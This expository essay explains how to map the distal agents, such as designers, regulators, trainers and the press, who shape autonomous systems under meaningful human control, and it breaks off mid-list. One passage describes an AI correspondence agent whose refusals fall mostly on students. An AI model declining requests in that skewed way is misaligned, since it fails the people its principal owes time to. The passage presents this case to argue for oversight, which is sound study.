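# Identifying the distal agents and stakeholders who influence an autonomous system

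## What distal agents are and why they are mapped

The distal agents of an autonomous system are the people and organisations that shape what it does without operating it, such as designers, suppliers, regulators and lawmakers. An autonomous system is a technical system that performs tasks with little or no human help while it runs, such as a driverless metro or a car that steers itself along a motorway. Researchers map distal agents because the person nearest to a system when it does harm often had little power over its behaviour, and some systems have no such person. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) includes this mapping as one step of a general procedure for keeping autonomous systems under human control.

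Suppose an automated car brakes a little late for someone stepping off a kerb. The driver influenced that event by switching the automation on and by watching the road or not. Engineers at the manufacturer chose how sure the software must be that an object is a person before the car brakes, and a supplier built the camera that produced the image. A test team decided which kinds of crossing to rehearse, and managers set the release date. How fast the driver could step in depended partly on who had taught them to use the automation, and quite possibly no one had. More distantly, a road authority placed the crossing, a regulator let the model onto public roads, and a legislature wrote the traffic code, influenced by voters and newspapers with opinions about how many road deaths are tolerable. The driver was the only one of these people in the car, but may have had the least influence on when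 it braked.

An agent is a person or organisation able to act on the system. Some writers, such as Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, apply the term to any entity with the capacity to act, including the automated vehicle itself. A stakeholder is anyone who can influence the system or is affected by it, and it helps to specify which. For example, a pedestrian is a stakeholder because the car may hit her, and a regulator is one because it can take the car off the road. Proximal agents, such as drivers and operators, work close to the system's moment-to-moment behaviour. Distal agents act on the system indirectly, through its design, testing, rules, resources or the training of its users.

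### From intentions to a scale of reasons

The terms proximal and distal come from the philosophy of action. In *Springs of Action* (1992), Alfred Mele distinguished proximal intentions, which concern what one is doing now, from distal intentions, which concern the future. He credited Michael Bratman with explaining what distal intentions are for. On Bratman's view, they are usually part of larger plans, which let people coordinate their activities over time and with one another. People also tend not to reconsider these intentions or form others that conflict with them. For example, someone who has decided to drive straight home after work doesn't reconsider at every junction, and declines an invitation to dinner across town.

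Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, extended the distinction from human action to the behaviour of machines. Their proximity scale orders human reasons by how closely each one influences what a system does. These reasons include intentions, plans, norms and values. Norms qualify because, as Joseph Raz argued in the 1970s, a rule coordinates a person's more immediate intentions much as a plan does. The intention to brake is at the near end of the scale, followed by the plan of getting home, then the traffic code and the values behind it. Drivers and users typically hold the reasons near the behaviour, while government typically holds those far from it.

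A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. Time is the simpler of the two. The intention to brake comes just before the braking, while a parliament may have passed the traffic code decades earlier. Only the order matters, not the number of seconds. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars whose controller on Earth wants it to steer away from a crater. The vehicle responds about fourteen minutes late, but the wish to steer is still the most proximal reason.

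Complexity is the more important difference between distal and proximal reasons. A distal reason such as "drive home" breaks down into taking one road and then another, and taking a road breaks down into braking, steering right and accelerating. The intention to brake does not normally break down any further. A distal reason therefore usually takes effect through more proximal ones, since nobody can drive home or obey a speed limit without making a particular car move in particular ways. A speed limit slows traffic only when a driver, or a system that someone designed, slows the car.

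Automation changes who supplies those last links. A train passenger who wants to reach the city by nine leaves every decision about speed and braking to the railway. The rider in an automated car does much the same, but perhaps no person intends each individual act of braking. Settings that engineers chose months earlier take the place of that intention, so a choice made long before the behaviour is causally very close to it.

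The scale mainly orders reasons, and it places people only by the reasons they typically hold. One person can appear on it twice, as a driver does by both planning the evening and pressing the pedal. Calvert and colleagues, who extended the scale to vehicles and roads, concede that the placement of some components is debatable but think it matters little. That seems right for finding distal agents, because leaving a supplier off the map is a much bigger mistake than placing it slightly too far out.

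### Meaningful human control

Interest in people beyond the operator grew out of a debate in the early 2010s among campaigners, lawyers and diplomats about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics doubted that such weapons could tell a combatant from a civilian, and many held that no machine should decide who dies. They also feared that nobody could be held responsible after a war crime. The campaign group Article 36 summed up these worries in the principle that human beings, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle, known as meaningful human control, won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it required.

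In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a human presence guarantees very little. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls nothing that matters. Their theory of control builds on the work of John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from a process inside one person's head to one that runs through several people and a machine, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

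Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to a thermometer, in which the mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. A system can produce good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect only the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

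Tracing is the condition that at least one person in the system's design or use understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for it. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver who has no control at the moment of the crash, but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. When many people contribute to a system, responsibility can trace back to someone other than the person operating it. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand that it will let her do what she ought to do. She cannot inspect everything, so she depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed to do their part, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them.

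Neither condition is specific to the operator. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of designers, programmers or legislators, and the person who satisfies the tracing condition may be anywhere in the chain of design and use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a person can have control in the moral sense without being close to the event in space or time. Control can even come from changing the system's surroundings. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if road planners give it a separate lane.

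Meaningful human control is about whether people are answerable for what a system does, so a system can be under such control and still be used wrongly. For example, a commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon on an unlawful attack, and gets the result he wanted, has that weapon under meaningful human control.

### The responsibility gap

The two conditions are meant to close the responsibility gap, which Andreas Matthias described in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that a person can be fairly blamed only if they could predict and control what happened, and that a machine that keeps learning makes both difficult. Later writers added that opacity and complexity have the same effect even in machines that don't learn.

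Definitions of a responsibility gap differ, and the difference affects what a map of agents can achieve. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) defines it more loosely, as an outcome where it is unclear who should have prevented it and who is responsible. A good map may resolve a gap of the looser kind, because a responsible person exists but is hard to identify. If nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, the map can only show this, and someone then has to redesign the roles.

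Santoni de Sio and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of gap, all of which the late-braking car can illustrate. After a crash, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame (a culpability gap). The driver may be unable to explain what the car did (a moral accountability gap), and the agency that approved the car may be unable to explain its decision to the public (a public accountability gap). The engineers may never have seen the pedestrian's safety as their own obligation (an active responsibility gap). This last gap is the strongest reason to map the distal agents early, because it arises before anyone is hurt.

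Seeing a gap of this sort typically requires looking at two or more agents. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a carmaker that knows the technical limits of its driving system, and how badly people supervise such systems, but shifts responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but overestimates the car. Tracing requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, and here nobody does both. An investigator who looks only at the driver sees inattention and misses the carmaker's part. Santoni de Sio and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of such a driver, who is blamed for something they could not control. As a remedy, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Checking that match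 requires first knowing who has the ability and authority.

Some people dispute that responsibility gaps exist, or that AI has produced a new kind. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the theory of meaningful human control is neutral on the question. The case for mapping distal agents largely holds either way. Even if someone is always responsible in principle, a regulator who wants to prevent the next accident still needs to know who could have changed what.

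A harder problem with tracking is that the theory does not settle whose reasons count, and every agent added to the map brings reasons that may conflict with the rest. The map shows whose reasons are involved but cannot rank them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample rule that a system should obey a proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one. In their example, a driver named John would rather pass the scene of a crash and go home, but his car overrides him and pulls over because the legal duty to help is more distal than his plan for the evening. They present this as one possible policy and say that others might favour the driver's freedom. Kozlovski goes further and argues that even properly weighed reasons sometimes fail to single out a best action.

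### Explicit distal updating

Distal agents still matter after the product leaves the factory because they can continue to influence it. Calvert and colleagues coined the term explicit distal updating for deliberate changes to the system or its users made from outside, such as a software update, a new rule or required training. They contrast it with implicit proximal updating, in which the driver or the software learns from events on the road, for instance by keeping a longer distance after a near miss. The other two combinations are possible but of little use to a designer. Explicit proximal changes, such as a driver setting a speed limiter, are just part of ordinary driving, and designers cannot plan on implicit distal ones, such as a road rebuilt for other reasons that might happen to improve control.

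In two cases from 2021, different agents arrived at the same sort of update. Tesla originally blocked video games on the central screen while the car was moving, but at the end of 2020 it made them playable on the road. The company said the games were for passengers only, but nothing stopped a driver from playing while the automation steered. After an outcry in the press, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within about a week Tesla locked the games in moving vehicles. Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet pages while moving, reported itself to the same regulator and recalled the cars.

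Mercedes-Benz and Tesla arrived at nearly identical fixes by different routes. Mercedes-Benz noticed the problem and acted. As Calvert and colleagues read the Tesla case, pressure from the public went through the press to the regulator, and only then to the manufacturer. Someone who mapped only the engineers would have understood the first case but missed most of the second. Neither update addressed the underlying problem, which is that people are bad at monitoring a mostly reliable machine.

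Updates can also take the form of training for the human. Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2020) on drivers of automated cars. When the situation required it, drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long to give the road their full attention as those who had specific training. Regulators and manufacturers decide whether drivers get such training, and Calvert and colleagues call these two groups the pivotal distal agents and say that others matter much less. They give no measurements to support this ranking, and it may not hold outside the car industry.

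### Calvert's three levels and five parts

Calvert set out to turn all this into something an engineer in any field could apply. He sorts an autonomous system's surroundings into three levels.

The innermost level includes the technology and its user, which together have operational control. Calvert calls both of them agents. A remote supervisor is a borderline case but belongs in this level because they can intervene directly. The middle level includes designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the environment in which the system runs. The outermost level includes government, regulators and society. Society mostly exerts influence indirectly, by putting pressure on regulators, manufacturers or users, often after an accident.

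Physical distance has little to do with an agent's level in this scheme. A pedestrian in front of the bumper belongs to the environment, and so shares the middle level with a designer who may live on another continent. The levels resemble the layers of a three-by-three oversight grid that other researchers made for autonomous weapons. Calvert's summary table comparing the two swaps the labels, putting "operational" in brackets after distal and "strategic / institutional" after proximal, but his text has them the right way round.

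The procedure for applying the scheme to a particular system has five parts:

1. Identify the sub-systems, and mark each as proximal or distal.
2. For the proximal ones, find the agents who can operate the technology, judge how well they can control it, and ask how they might learn to do it better.
3. For the distal ones, find the agents and stakeholders who can exert influence from further away, and examine what they can do.
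4. For tracing, follow the chain of control from agents to technology, check that the people along it have the knowledge and ability they need, and look for back-ups. (An earlier scoring method, the evaluation cascade, puts numbers on part of this.)
5. For tracking, work out where human intentions and reasons enter the design, and how distal agents can take part in designing and evaluating the system.

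The third part concerns distal agents, and Calvert gives it only a paragraph. It covers three questions: who can exert control or influence over the system during design, evaluation or operation; how able each of them is to affect the design and the control process; and what explicit distal updating each could feasibly bring about. He adds that the analyst should consider how to evaluate the system during testing and in use.

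The second and third questions can have different answers, though they are easy to confuse. For the late-braking car, a legislature has the most authority of anyone on the list but cannot change the braking software this month. The engineer who maintains that software could write the change in an afternoon but may need three signatures to release it.

Calvert developed the framework without collecting data or running a field trial. He used conceptual synthesis, a method that takes existing concepts apart and recombines them into a working model. He reviewed the literature on defence, automated driving and healthcare, which he chose from a shortlist of seven safety-critical fields. He compared meaningful human control with five neighbouring concepts, derived nine principles and built the framework on them. He consulted six experts about which neighbouring concepts to include, but did not ask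 them to test the result. The check he reports is that the framework contains the principles he built it from, and his healthcare example is a sketch of how one might proceed.

There is no evidence yet that two teams using the procedure on the same system would find the same agents, or that using it makes a system safer. Calvert asks readers to treat it as guidance and leaves the details to people who know the field.

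## Deciding who belongs on the map and finding them

Calvert asks for a list of distal agents but gives no instructions for drawing one up. Two analysts studying the same car could list five names or five hundred. Much of the difference would come from where they decide the system ends, a choice they may not notice making.

### Where the system ends

Driverless metros show how much depends on this choice. There were 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities in 2018, according to Calvert and colleagues. They know of no major accident on any of them caused primarily by a failure of the automation, though they add that data on minor mishaps is thin. They attribute this record to tracks separated from other traffic and people, central control rooms, and double doors between train and platform.

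Suppose an analyst listing the distal agents of such a metro draws the boundary around the train and its software. The list then includes the company that built the train, the supplier of the control software, the engineers and testers at both companies, and whoever certifies the result.

Next, suppose the analyst includes the users. On a driverless train these are mainly the control-room staff, since passengers don't operate anything. The list now also includes the people who train those staff, write their procedures and design their screens and alarms.

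The widest boundary includes the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the technology and the people, organisations, rules and infrastructure it depends on. This adds the civil engineers who laid out the track, the station architects, the maker of the platform doors and whichever government paid for a separate line. These people did much to make the metro safe, but both narrower boundaries leave them out.

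Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the widest boundary for automated driving and count drivers, policymakers and traffic regulations as parts of the system. But a policymaker who is part of the system can't very well influence it from outside. The easiest solution is to use two boundaries. The narrower one contains the technology and its user, if it has one, and matches Calvert's innermost level. The wider one contains the whole sociotechnical system, which an analyst can search for the people who influence what is inside the narrower one.

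A narrow boundary is a bad choice for finding distal agents, though it is fine for some jobs, such as deciding which team should fix a bug. It leaves out everyone who could make the device safer by changing its surroundings, as well as people who could accidentally make it less safe. Calvert and colleagues report that operators of automated buses and mining vehicles have had trouble coordinating software updates between the vehicles and the infrastructure around them. An analyst who drew the boundary at the vehicle would not know who maintains that infrastructure.

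### An inclusion test and a stopping rule

A wide search needs a strict test for who gets onto the map. The test below and the stopping rule that follows it are the author's own proposals and don't come from the literature on meaningful human control. Nobody has yet checked whether different analysts would get the same answers using them.

> Could this agent feasibly change the system's design, the evidence used to decide whether to release it, or the conditions in which people use it?

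An act is feasible if the agent has the authority, means and knowledge to do it, or could realistically get them in the period under study. That period is in the past for an accident investigation and in the future for a new design. The analyst writes down the act, who would receive it and what it would change, and leaves the agent off the map if nobody can fill in all three.

In the late-braking car example, the camera supplier could change the design by offering the carmaker a better sensor. A testing contractor could change the evidence for release by adding crossings in the rain to its tests. The road authority could change the conditions of use by moving the crossing, and an insurer could do so by refusing to cover automated driving at night. A shareholder with a fifth of the company could probably help to replace the managers who set the release date, but a shareholder with ten shares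 could not. So the test can distinguish between people who would all be labelled "investors".

The stopping rule is to follow each chain of influence outwards until the next agent adds no new act to the map. In the case of the Tesla video games, Tesla could lock the games, the regulator could open an investigation, and newspapers could report that people were playing at the wheel. Newspaper readers could complain to any of the three, and one entry for complaints from the public covers them all. The readers' friends could also only complain, so the chain ends with the readers. Where two agents could perform the same act, both names go in the same entry, since one may turn out to be the back-up for the other.

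The word "feasible" is the weak point of the test, because a company that doesn't want to make a change has an incentive to call it infeasible. It helps to ask someone outside the company as well. The test concerns what an agent could do, so a regulator that has never inspected anything still passes if it could start inspecting now.

### Influencing a system, being affected by it, and having reasons that count

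The pedestrian in front of the late-braking car fails the inclusion test, because the car affects her but she has no influence over it. Many definitions of a stakeholder include both people who have influence and people who are only affected. Edward Freeman, who introduced the concept into the study of organisations in 1984, counted anyone who can affect, or is affected by, what an organisation sets out to do. Value-sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account early in the design of technology, leaves influence out of its definition. Its direct stakeholders interact with a system, and its indirect stakeholders are affected by it.

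Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, tested the definition from value-sensitive design on an imaginary tool that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. Judges use the tool when they set sentences. The argument starts from two premises:

1. A person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the tool or are affected by it.
2. Designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder.

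Ajmani and colleagues then consider whether different people qualify. A judge does, as she should. But so does the owner of a for-profit prison, since a tool that predicts too much reoffending would fill his cells. The designers should therefore value his perspective, which Ajmani and colleagues consider absurd. A legislator never uses the tool and is hardly affected by it, so the designers would have no reason to consult her, even if the tool has major consequences for public policy.

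Ajmani and colleagues argue that a legislator's claim to be heard can rest on her legitimacy, even if the system doesn't affect her. Angry voters can remove most legislators, so they imagine one elected for life. She might still end up in court herself one day, but that is true of everyone, and counting it would give a corrupt legislator a bigger stake than an honest one. They then imagine a "divine alien legislator", duly elected by the people of Earth, who lives light years away and is neither affected by what happens on Earth nor interested in it. Anyone who thinks the designers should still hear her view has to accept that interaction and effect are not all that matters.

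The alien legislator is also a pure example of a distal agent, because she has a great deal of influence and nothing at stake. An analyst who used the definition from value-sensitive design would leave her off the map, and might leave off real lawmakers for the same reason. The prison owner's case is absurd only because of the second premise, which a map of influence doesn't need. If he could persuade courts to adopt the tool, he belongs on the map, though including him gives his wishes no weight. His influence would be improper, which makes it more important to record.

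#### Power, legitimacy and urgency

To repair the definition, Ajmani and colleagues use a scheme that Mitchell, Agle and Wood published in 1997. The scheme counts anyone with power, legitimacy or urgency as a stakeholder, and ranks stakeholders by the combination of these attributes they have. Ajmani and colleagues give the example of a researcher who studies such tools and has a paper due. She has plenty of urgency but neither power nor legitimacy. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call people in her position "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears" and would not rank them above people with either of the other attributes.

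Power is the only criterion for inclusion on a map of influence. A defendant whom the tool wrongly labels as dangerous has legitimacy and urgency but almost no power, so he is left off, even though protecting people like him is one of the reasons to control the tool. A sensible analyst therefore keeps a separate list of affected people and compares it with the map. If nobody on the map has both the means and a reason to act for the defendant, the comparison reveals a serious problem that neither list would show alone. Urgency is worth rechecking because it can change suddenly, for instance when a crash prompts residents of a quiet neighbourhood to start a campaign.

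Ajmani and colleagues also try a definition based on legitimacy alone, on which a person counts if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. This excludes the prison owner, because the tool owes him nothing beyond what it owes everybody. But if his company had paid for the tool, the contract would make him count again, which is an uncomfortable result when so many technologies have commercial funders. Ajmani and colleagues also infer that the alien legislator counts because people elected her, but their definition requires an obligation towards her. Their argument needs a further premise, such as that designers owe elected lawmakers a hearing, which seems plausible.

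People who fit a good definition of a stakeholder can still have conflicting interests. Ajmani and colleagues imagine a disagreement between the prison owner and a previously convicted person from a racial minority. They use critical race theory to prioritise the previously convicted person as a member of a marginalised group. Someone with another theory of justice might rank the two differently, and naming the theory lets others challenge it.

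#### Whose reasons a system should track

Santoni de Sio and colleagues admit that the tracking condition does not help identify the people whose reasons count in a given situation. They think this is mostly for society to decide, and don't think anyone should standardise it once and for all. The proximity scale helps to arrange the candidates once someone has proposed them.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a more definite answer for AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals through many steps with little supervision. Its example is the head of a research group who hands her correspondence to an agent. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour, so she can't check each one. Each refusal looks reasonable by itself, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on her students, because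 students tend to ask at short notice.

Baum and colleagues argue that the system should track the reasons that come with the roles of its principal, the person who delegates the work. An academic, for example, ought to make time for the students she supervises, has to keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her university, and has agreed to her funder's conditions as a grant holder. She writes these reasons down in advance in a "normative agenda", along with the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the system's authority and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards she inspects what the system did and revises the agenda.

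The appeal to roles partly answers Veluwenkamp's worry that some reasons apply to everyone. A system that tracks such a reason isn't tracking any particular person, so tracking can't show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that even if confidentiality is ultimately a reason for everyone, it enters the agenda as a duty this woman has as a member of this university. They accept that this limits their account to cases where there is a principal with roles.

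Roles also help identify distal agents. The duty of confidentiality leads to the university that wrote the policy, and the grant conditions lead to the funder. Both could change how the system handles her messages, so both pass the inclusion test. The students are affected but may have no such power. Even so, Baum and colleagues want affected people to contribute when the principal inspects the results.

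Finding the right principal is much harder for a machine in a public place. The rider, the owner, the carmaker and the road authority all entrust something to an automated car, and each has roles that bring different reasons. Baum and colleagues' approach would help spell out what each ought to want, but it wouldn't settle which of them the car should obey. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave that decision to society, which still has to make it.

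### Whether designers and regulators are enough

Calvert and colleagues think vehicle designers and regulators matter far more than other distal agents, which would make the map much smaller. Their view is more plausible than it sounds, because they define a vehicle designer as any party involved in designing any part of the vehicle, which includes the camera supplier. One of these two groups also usually takes the last step in changing a car, since the carmaker controls the software and the state can force the carmaker to alter it.

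Their own cases fit the claim badly when we look at earlier steps. In the Tesla case, the press prompted the regulator to act. In the case of the metros, the people who separated the tracks and installed the platform doors need not have designed or regulated a train. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Calvert and colleagues describe infrastructure as just as important as the humans and the vehicle.

Driver training is another reason for doubt. In a focus group described by Santoni de Sio and colleagues, eleven Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand the assistance functions in their cars. Some of them also doubted that such training should exist, because they thought the responsibility should not lie with the driver. Dealers, driving schools and the examiners themselves could all help drivers understand these functions.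 A map restricted to designers and regulators would leave these groups out, so it could not show that none of them is responsible for doing this.

Calvert's later work also includes society, and the earlier claim is best treated as advice about where to start. Designers and regulators will normally be the first two entries on the map, and an analyst with only an afternoon should spend it on them. Stopping there would be a mistake, particularly outside the car industry, where the organisation that buys a system may have more influence over it than its designers or regulators.

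### The objection that society includes everyone

If the map includes society, it may seem to include everybody, which would make it useless. Value-sensitive design has the same problem because, as Ajmani and colleagues note, every human could in theory be an indirect stakeholder. Practitioners have responded by concentrating on "key" stakeholders, but they choose these at their own discretion, so the problem of whom to include remains.

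Society as a whole fails the inclusion test because it can't perform an act. A newspaper can publish an investigation, a consumer group can sue, a union can refuse to work with a machine, and voters can reject a proposal in a referendum. The analyst should replace "society" with every such agent that passes the test, and there are usually only a few.

This replacement leaves out shared attitudes about how many road deaths are tolerable. These attitudes influence lawmakers, but no one in particular holds them on behalf of the rest or could change them by a feasible act. They fit better on the proximity scale, as values, than on a map of agents. The main weakness of this approach is that it overlooks people who have not organised yet. Residents who have never met can form an effective campaign within weeks of an accident on their street, so a map that was accurate before the accident may need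 new entries afterwards.

### Ways of finding the agents

The inclusion test works only on candidates that someone has already thought of. Each method of finding candidates misses different people, so it makes sense to combine several. Desk methods are quicker than interviews and should usually come first, but interviews correct errors in the documents.

#### Templates by level

The quickest method is to take a ready-made set of levels, such as Calvert's three, and ask who occupies each one. This forces the analyst to think about legislators and trainers even when the project's engineers never mention them. But a template lists only kinds of agent, so the analyst still has to find the actual organisations. It also discourages the analyst from looking for kinds it leaves out. Calvert's example is a framework for autonomous weapons that Kwik published in 2022, which is built around the system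 and its operational environment and includes the operator as the only human agent. Calvert believes that Kwik left out distal influence on purpose, but an analyst who relied on the framework would still miss governments, however carefully they applied it.

#### A grid of layers and periods

The three-by-three oversight grid for autonomous weapons adds time to the levels. Its rows are the technical layer, the socio-technical layer where people work with the technology, and the governance layer where institutions set the rules. Its columns are before, during and after deployment. The version below lists the instruments the Dutch armed forces use to control weapons in general.

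| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process, run by the military itself | Evaluation for parliament, sometimes followed by a second review five years later |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who can use different levels of control over a weapon's release | After-action report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecution office |
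| Technical | Weapon control status, which sets how tightly people control the weapon | Feedback loop in some guided missiles, none in most weapons after launch | Battle damage assessment |

The cells contain instruments, so the analyst has to ask who issues, operates or reads each one. Asking this about the after-action report, for example, identifies the military police and the public prosecutor, whom few people would list from memory.

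The grid is especially good at showing where agents are missing. A fully autonomous weapon selects its own means of reaching a goal that people have set, so nobody controls its specific actions while it runs, and the middle cell is empty. The cell above it is also weak because no independent institution monitors the targeting process. A template with levels but no periods would hide both gaps, since each level has plenty of agents before and after deployment.

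However, the "before" column in the Dutch version starts with the mission, after the weapon has been built. The table lists no manufacturer, software supplier or test team. An analyst using the grid for a car or a metro should add an earlier column for design and testing, or the grid will omit the people who made most of the important decisions.

#### Legal role lists

Laws that impose duties have to specify who bears them, which makes them convenient lists of agents. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, groups six roles under the heading of "operator":

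- the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under their own name
- the deployer, who uses a system under their own authority, other than for private purposes
- the product manufacturer, who sells a product with the system in it under their own name
- the authorised representative, who acts in the EU for a provider based elsewhere
- the importer, who brings a system from outside the EU onto its market
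- the distributor, who makes the system available further along the supply chain

An organisation can move between these roles. For instance, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. An analyst should therefore ask what each organisation does with a system, whatever role its contract gives it.

Because the roles carry legal duties, there is often a document that names who holds them, which is an advantage over a template. But some of those who can influence a system are not operators under the Act, including legislators, funders, journalists and the European Commission, which enforces parts of the Act. The Act also leaves cars and trains mostly to their own safety laws, and according to its preamble it should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The analyst has to find out which law applies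 before using its list, and quite often several laws will apply, with different lists.

#### Supply-chain tracing

Another method is to trace the finished product's components, data and services back to the companies that provided them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh drew attention to these supply chains in 2023. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises this line of work, noting that AI systems have become more modular and that responsibility for developing, deploying and operating them now falls on many actors instead of one organisation. Tracing can reveal specialised suppliers that no template mentions and the final user has never heard of.

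The main difficulty is a lack of records. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* reports that there is relatively little empirical documentation of the relationships between these organisations, so the analyst will often have to ask the companies directly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why their answers may not help much. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks come from how components interact, and appear only when the system is in use.

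This third reason matters most for a map. A complete list of suppliers, each with a sound component, may still not show who was supposed to check that the components work together. It helps to list that task separately and look for whoever is responsible for it. Tracing also misses regulators, newspapers and neighbours, because it follows contracts and deliveries. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that the analysis should include anyone who contributes to creating or increasing a risk. The inclusion test is slightly broader, because it also includes people who contributed nothing to the risk but could reduce it.

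#### Interviews that lead to further names

Social scientists often find people by asking each interviewee whom to talk to next, a technique called snowball sampling. To find distal agents, an analyst might ask an engineer who would have to agree before the braking software could change, then ask everyone the engineer names the same question. By the same stopping rule as before, the interviews can end once the people being named add no new acts. Snowball sampling is probably the best way to find people with informal influence, such as a manager who has no formal say over a release but whom nobody dares to overrule.

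Interviewees who are asked to name other stakeholders name people they know. If all the interviews start with people at the manufacturer, the map will show the people they already know. Starting with several people who don't know each other reduces this problem, especially if one of them represents the people the system affects.

#### Public registers, and what people add to them

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, which seem like a convenient place to find agents. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a system people could map from the register of an anonymous Dutch city. The register covered eighteen algorithms in use and two retired ones. The researchers chose Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare benefits to an applicant's data and recommends a decision to a caseworker. Avola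 is less autonomous than a driverless metro because the caseworker makes the final decision, but the method would work for either.

Eight people took part: four from the municipality, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. After preliminary interviews and a first workshop, six of them attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops, one for municipal staff and one for outsiders. De Troya and colleagues gave each participant a worksheet with eleven questions and a large printed map they had based mainly on the register. The participants spent 40 minutes correcting the map alone, then 40 comparing notes with the others. De Troya and colleagues merged the six maps into one and used it for a safety analysis based on who directs whom.

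The groups added very different things. Municipal staff filled in the political hierarchy. They explained that the city's aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and that the aldermen rely on risk assessment results to approve or reject systems. The aldermen answer to the city council, and above the council are the interior ministry and the two houses of parliament.

Civil society staff concentrated on ways to complain. They added the data protection authority, the civil courts, the ombudsman and routes under the AI Act to the city's own procedure, which was already in the register. They also asked which body could hold Bizzomate, the contractor that developed Avola, to account. The ombudsman's staff contributed the least. They added counsellors and youth support organisations that might help an applicant, and one staff member said that their work starts from "the human interest"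 and that thinking in systems is completely different.

Discussing the map also revealed people who are easy to miss when reading the register. According to the register, Avola makes no decisions and the caseworker is in charge. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that this leaves out the conditions in which caseworkers decide. A caseworker who disagrees with Avola may be short of time and may have to justify the disagreement to quality assurance staff. If so, those staff influence how often caseworkers overrule the software, although they neither built it nor use it.

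This is good evidence that a register is a weak source by itself and that it matters whom one asks, but much weaker evidence that the final map was complete. De Troya and colleagues had no independent list of agents to compare it with, and they studied one tool in one city. They left out the developers, who could most directly change the software, because they were mainly interested in the register. The eight participants also included no caseworkers, who use the software, and no benefit applicants, whom it affects most. An analyst who copied the method should invite all three groups, and should check the names again before relying on them, since another company has already bought Bizzomate.

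## Drawing how influence reaches the system

In the case of the late-braking car, the legislature influences the regulator, the regulator influences the carmaker, and only the carmaker's engineers can change the software. An analyst needs to draw this chain to find where it could fail, because a list of names doesn't show how each party influences the car.

Engineers have a well-developed method for this called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which they use to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, because the parts interact badly. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The cause was the simulator's software, which left out the slight dip of the nose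 that pilots feel as an aircraft stops. Without that cue, they braked harder and longer than necessary. Blaming the pilots or buying stronger pedals would not have fixed the software. The programmers were indirectly influencing how the pilots braked, probably without knowing it.

STPA has four steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws who controls whom, looks for commands that could lead to a loss, and asks why anyone would give such a command or why a good one might fail. Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, plus many more, and cost less. They are describing their own method, so their claim deserves some caution.

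### Starting from the losses

A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river or a leak of private data. Listing the losses brings into the analysis people who are affected by a system but aren't on the map of influence because they can't influence it. The pedestrian is one of them, and her death is the first loss on the list.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint, which is what everyone in the diagram should be helping to enforce. For the late-braking car, one set might be:

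- Loss: a person outside the car dies or is injured.
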